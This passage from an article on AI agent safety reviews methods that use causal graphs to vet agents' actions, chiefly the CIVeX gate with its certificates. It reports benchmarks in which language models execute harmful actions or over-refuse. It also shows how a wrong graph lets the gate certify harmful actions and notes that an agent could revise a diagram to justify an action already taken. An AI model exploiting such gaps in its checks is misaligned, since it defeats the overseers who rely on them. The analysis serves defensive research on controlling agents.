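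Long and colleagues saw this kind of failure with one version of GPT-3.5, which was overconfident. Their method accepted wrong directions even at a low tolerance for risk, although it kept the true graph as often as promised with simulated experts who fitted the assumption. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *CauTion* that each accepted direction can force others, so one mistake may spread.

Peng and colleagues consult the language model only where three statistical algorithms disagree. On a network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs and were right on 99.6% of those. That leaves about 97 disputed pairs, and about 11 errors among the agreed pairs that nobody reviews. The method tests the language model on 30 agreed pairs and uses its score to weight its vote on the disputed ones. This assumes that the model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed ones,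 which seems optimistic because disputed pairs are probably harder. The final graph was 28 edits from the true one, compared with 69 for the next-best method that used a language model.

*AgentCBO* (2026), a system for choosing experiments, limits the language model further. The model may propose causal graphs, but it never chooses interventions or sees their results, and a separate check determines whether a new graph replaces the old one. Similar limits for harm models would make it harder for an agent to revise a diagram to justify an action it has already taken.

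### Letting an expert's graph outrank the model

Most of these methods need data, which an agent facing a rare harm won't have. An expert's causal graph can replace the data. In *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning*, Basu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models plan how to assemble or repair seven household objects, including a lamp, a bicycle and a toilet. At each step, the model proposed joining, inspecting or replacing something, and software compared the proposal with a human causal graph of the object.

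The researchers set their confidence in the human graph at 0.9, so a step that the graph didn't support started at 0.1. If the language model proposed such a step, the software averaged 0.1 with its confidence in the model, which was 0.7 for the two reasoning models. The result, 0.4, was below 0.9, so the planner took a step from the human graph. If each repetition of the proposal averages in another 0.7, the figure approaches 0.7 and never reaches 0.9, although Basu and colleagues say that the model can override the human graph by repeating itself often enough. With these settings, the planner used the reasoning models' unsupported steps only after it had run out of steps from the human graph.

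Adding the human graph raised the average reward for repairs by 57% for GPT-4o, 9.6% for o3-mini and 12% for o4-mini. Some of this gain had little to do with causes, because the software also blocked steps that the model had already tried or that involved nonexistent parts. But in one case, o3-mini kept treating a simplified wall lamp as if it had a socket, and adding the human graph raised its reward for that lamp from 56.7% to 90% of the maximum.

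The research team drew the human graphs and chose the confidence values without testing others. A wrong graph also did little harm here, because the planner only lost a turn. An expert's graph with the same authority over an agent would do more damage if it omitted the path from deletion to the lost record.

### CIVeX: no action without a certificate

*CIVeX*, which Fabio Rovai of the London company Tesseract Academy published in May 2026, is a gate between an agent and its tools. People supply a causal graph in advance. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the gate asks whether that graph and past records are enough to estimate the action's effect on a chosen outcome. It then returns one of four verdicts:

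- **EXECUTE**: the gate can estimate the effect, even a pessimistic estimate is at least zero, and the cost is within a limit.
- **REJECT**: the gate can estimate the effect, but the pessimistic estimate is negative or the cost is too high.
- **EXPERIMENT**: the records can't settle the question, but the action is reversible and cheap enough to try at random.
- **ABSTAIN**: the records can't settle the question and an experiment isn't acceptable.

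The pessimistic estimate is a lower confidence bound, roughly

lower bound = estimated effect − 1.645 × standard error

If the method's assumptions hold, the true effect falls below this bound at most 5% of the time. An EXECUTE verdict comes with a certificate that records the graph, the assumptions, the reasoning that allows the estimate, the estimate, its lower bound, a fingerprint of the data and a risk limit. An auditor can use the certificate to replay the decision.

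In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to make searches faster. The graph shows two confounders, the numbers of queries and writes, which affect both whether a table gets an index and how fast it responds. After adjusting for them, the gate estimates that the index would save 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The cost is 0.05 and the limit is 0.5, so the verdict is EXECUTE. If the graph also marked a hidden common cause, the gate would call for an experiment or abstain.

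The certificate covers only the outcome someone chose, which here is speed. Its risk entry is just the action's cost of 0.05. If the chosen outcome for cleaning a disk were free space, deleting the logs would get an excellent certificate, which would not show the loss of the audit record.

Rovai proves that the probability of an action being both executed and harmful is at most 5%. The proof requires a correct graph, a valid estimator, cases that don't affect one another, and records of both acting and not acting in all the relevant circumstances. The 5% is measured against all proposed actions, not just the executed ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate executes 100, as many as 50 of those could be harmful without exceeding the limit. The paper's abstract calls the bound "per-execute", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

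### How much of the benefit comes from experiments

Rovai tested the gate on 1,890 simulated decisions about tasks such as restarting services and retaining logs, and about half of the actions were harmful. With moderate confounding, past records usually indicated correctly whether an action would help or harm. With adversarial confounding, Rovai made a hidden cause strong enough that harmful actions looked helpful and vice versa. The score rewards helpful actions and correct refusals, and deducts a smaller amount for missed opportunities.

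| Method | Moderate: harmful actions executed / score | Adversarial: harmful actions executed / score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of effects | 0% / 2.90 | 0% / 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% / 2.29 | 0% / 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning first | 0.2% / 2.28 | 0% / 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 2.3% / 2.08 | 1.0% / 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 5.7% / 1.87 | 10.2% / 1.57 |
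| Rule that trusts past correlations | 0% / 2.90 | 28.3% / −0.27 |
| Refuse everything | 0% / 1.43 | 0% / 0.99 |

The language models received the same graph as the gate and a summary of the same data. When Opus reasoned first, it nearly matched the gate under moderate confounding. Under adversarial confounding, it made no unsafe errors but often refused when the gate would have run an experiment. Sonnet executed a few harmful actions in both settings. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better. Under moderate confounding, trusting past correlations worked perfectly, so the gate lost about a fifth of the available score by being cautious.

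Rovai also ran the gate without experiments. Under moderate confounding, its score fell from 2.29 to 2.04, so experiments accounted for about 29% of its advantage over refusing everything. Under adversarial confounding, the score fell to 0.99, the same as refusing everything, so experiments accounted for the whole advantage. The experiments were idealised, because the simulator returned clean randomised data whenever one was available, whereas an agent can't run an experiment on deleting a unique file.

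### A confounder silently left out

Rovai tested wrong graphs by replacing some known confounders with a marked hidden common cause. The gate still executed no harmful actions, but helpful executions fell from 32.4% of cases to 17.9%. This is the safest kind of wrong graph, because marking a hidden cause already marks the records as unreliable for the gate. The test didn't cover graphs that simply omit a confounder, as all three of o1's statin graphs omitted cholesterol.

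An omission like that defeats the guarantee. Suppose the outcome equals θ times the action, plus β times a hidden cause, plus noise. If the graph lacks the hidden cause, the gate compares cases where people acted with cases where they didn't, and estimates

θ + β × (average hidden cause when people acted − average when they didn't)

Everything after θ is bias. The lower bound allows for chance but not for bias, and more data reduces only the allowance for chance.

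Deleting is really worth −0.8 to an agent that doesn't check for a backup. In the careful administrators' records, deleting adds 1.0 and the record is lost 1% of the time either way, so the estimate is about +1.0. With 500 records split evenly, the standard error is about 0.18 and the lower bound about 0.71. A larger archive would only make the certificate look stronger, since with 50,000 records the bound rises to about 0.97. The gate would almost always execute a harmful action that, according to the proof, it should execute at most 5% of the time. If the graph included the backup, the gate would have no data on deletions without one, so it could not properly issue a certificate.

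Four months later, *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) measured the damage by attacking the gate's graphs. The percentages are shares of all proposed actions, and each pair of rows uses its own simulated data.

| Graph given to the gate | Harmful actions executed | Helpful actions executed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause marked | 0% | 38.0% |
| Hidden cause left out | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| Mediator's arrow correct | 0% | 51.1% |
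| Mediator's arrow reversed | 48.9% | 0% |

With the hidden cause left out, 91% of the actions that the gate executed were harmful, and all of them had valid certificates. When the hidden cause was less than half as strong, leaving it out did no harm and improved the score, because the gate ran fewer experiments. Nobody could tell from the certificate whether leaving out the cause was harmful.

The reversed arrow is the same kind of error as draft C's. In the harmful cases, the action added 1.0 directly and subtracted 3.0 through a mediator, for a total of −2.0. With the arrow reversed, the gate treated the mediator as a confounder and held it fixed, so it counted only the +1.0 and executed the action. When the graph instead showed an effect of the outcome as a confounder, the gate became too cautious. Helpful executions fell from 52.9% to 7.9%, and the gate executed no harmful actions.

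Rovai then had the gate run a randomised trial before executing a certified action and compare the result with the certificate. The gate refused every action that failed the trial or couldn't be tested this way, which removed all the harmful executions. When the model omitted the hidden cause, restoring safety took 127 experiments per 1,050 actions. Recovering the helpful actions that the gate had wrongly rejected took another 614. The total of 741 was the same as when the hidden cause was marked from the start. A developer could easily stop after the first 127, because wrongly refusing an action causes no visible damage.

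Only about 71% of the simulated actions could be trialled safely. When the gate executed the others untested, harmful executions returned, at a rate of 4.3%. Rovai acknowledges that trials are impossible for irreversible actions, where verification matters most. The simulations also don't show how often real graphs contain these errors.

### Choosing whether to act, test, ask or refuse

A drafted harm model should therefore be able to make an agent more careful but never less. A danger in the draft gives the agent a reason to test or ask. The agent shouldn't gain extra permission when the draft shows no danger, because the draft looks the same whether a harm was left out or doesn't exist. For the same reason, the draft shouldn't decide which actions are reversible. The people who run the system can keep a list of those actions, along with a rough estimate of the worst loss each type of command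 could cause.

| | Small possible loss | Large possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can undo the action | Act, then check the result | Test the undo, then act |
| It can't undo the action but can try it on a copy | Test, then act | Test, then ask |
| It can do neither | Ask | Ask, and refuse without a clear yes |

The agent shouldn't refuse as soon as it gets a warning, because language models add many spurious arrows and leaving work unfinished has downsides too. It should first look for another action that completes the task and is higher in the table.

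In the full-disk example, compressing the logs is that action. The agent can undo it once it has confirmed that the compressed file opens, so it doesn't need permission. Deleting the logs starts in the bottom half of the right-hand column. If the agent restores the audit record from a backup on a separate disk and finds it intact, it can undo the deletion, so it may go ahead. If the restore fails, it should compress the logs instead. If there isn't room to compress them, it should ask an administrator and leave the logs alone until someone answers.
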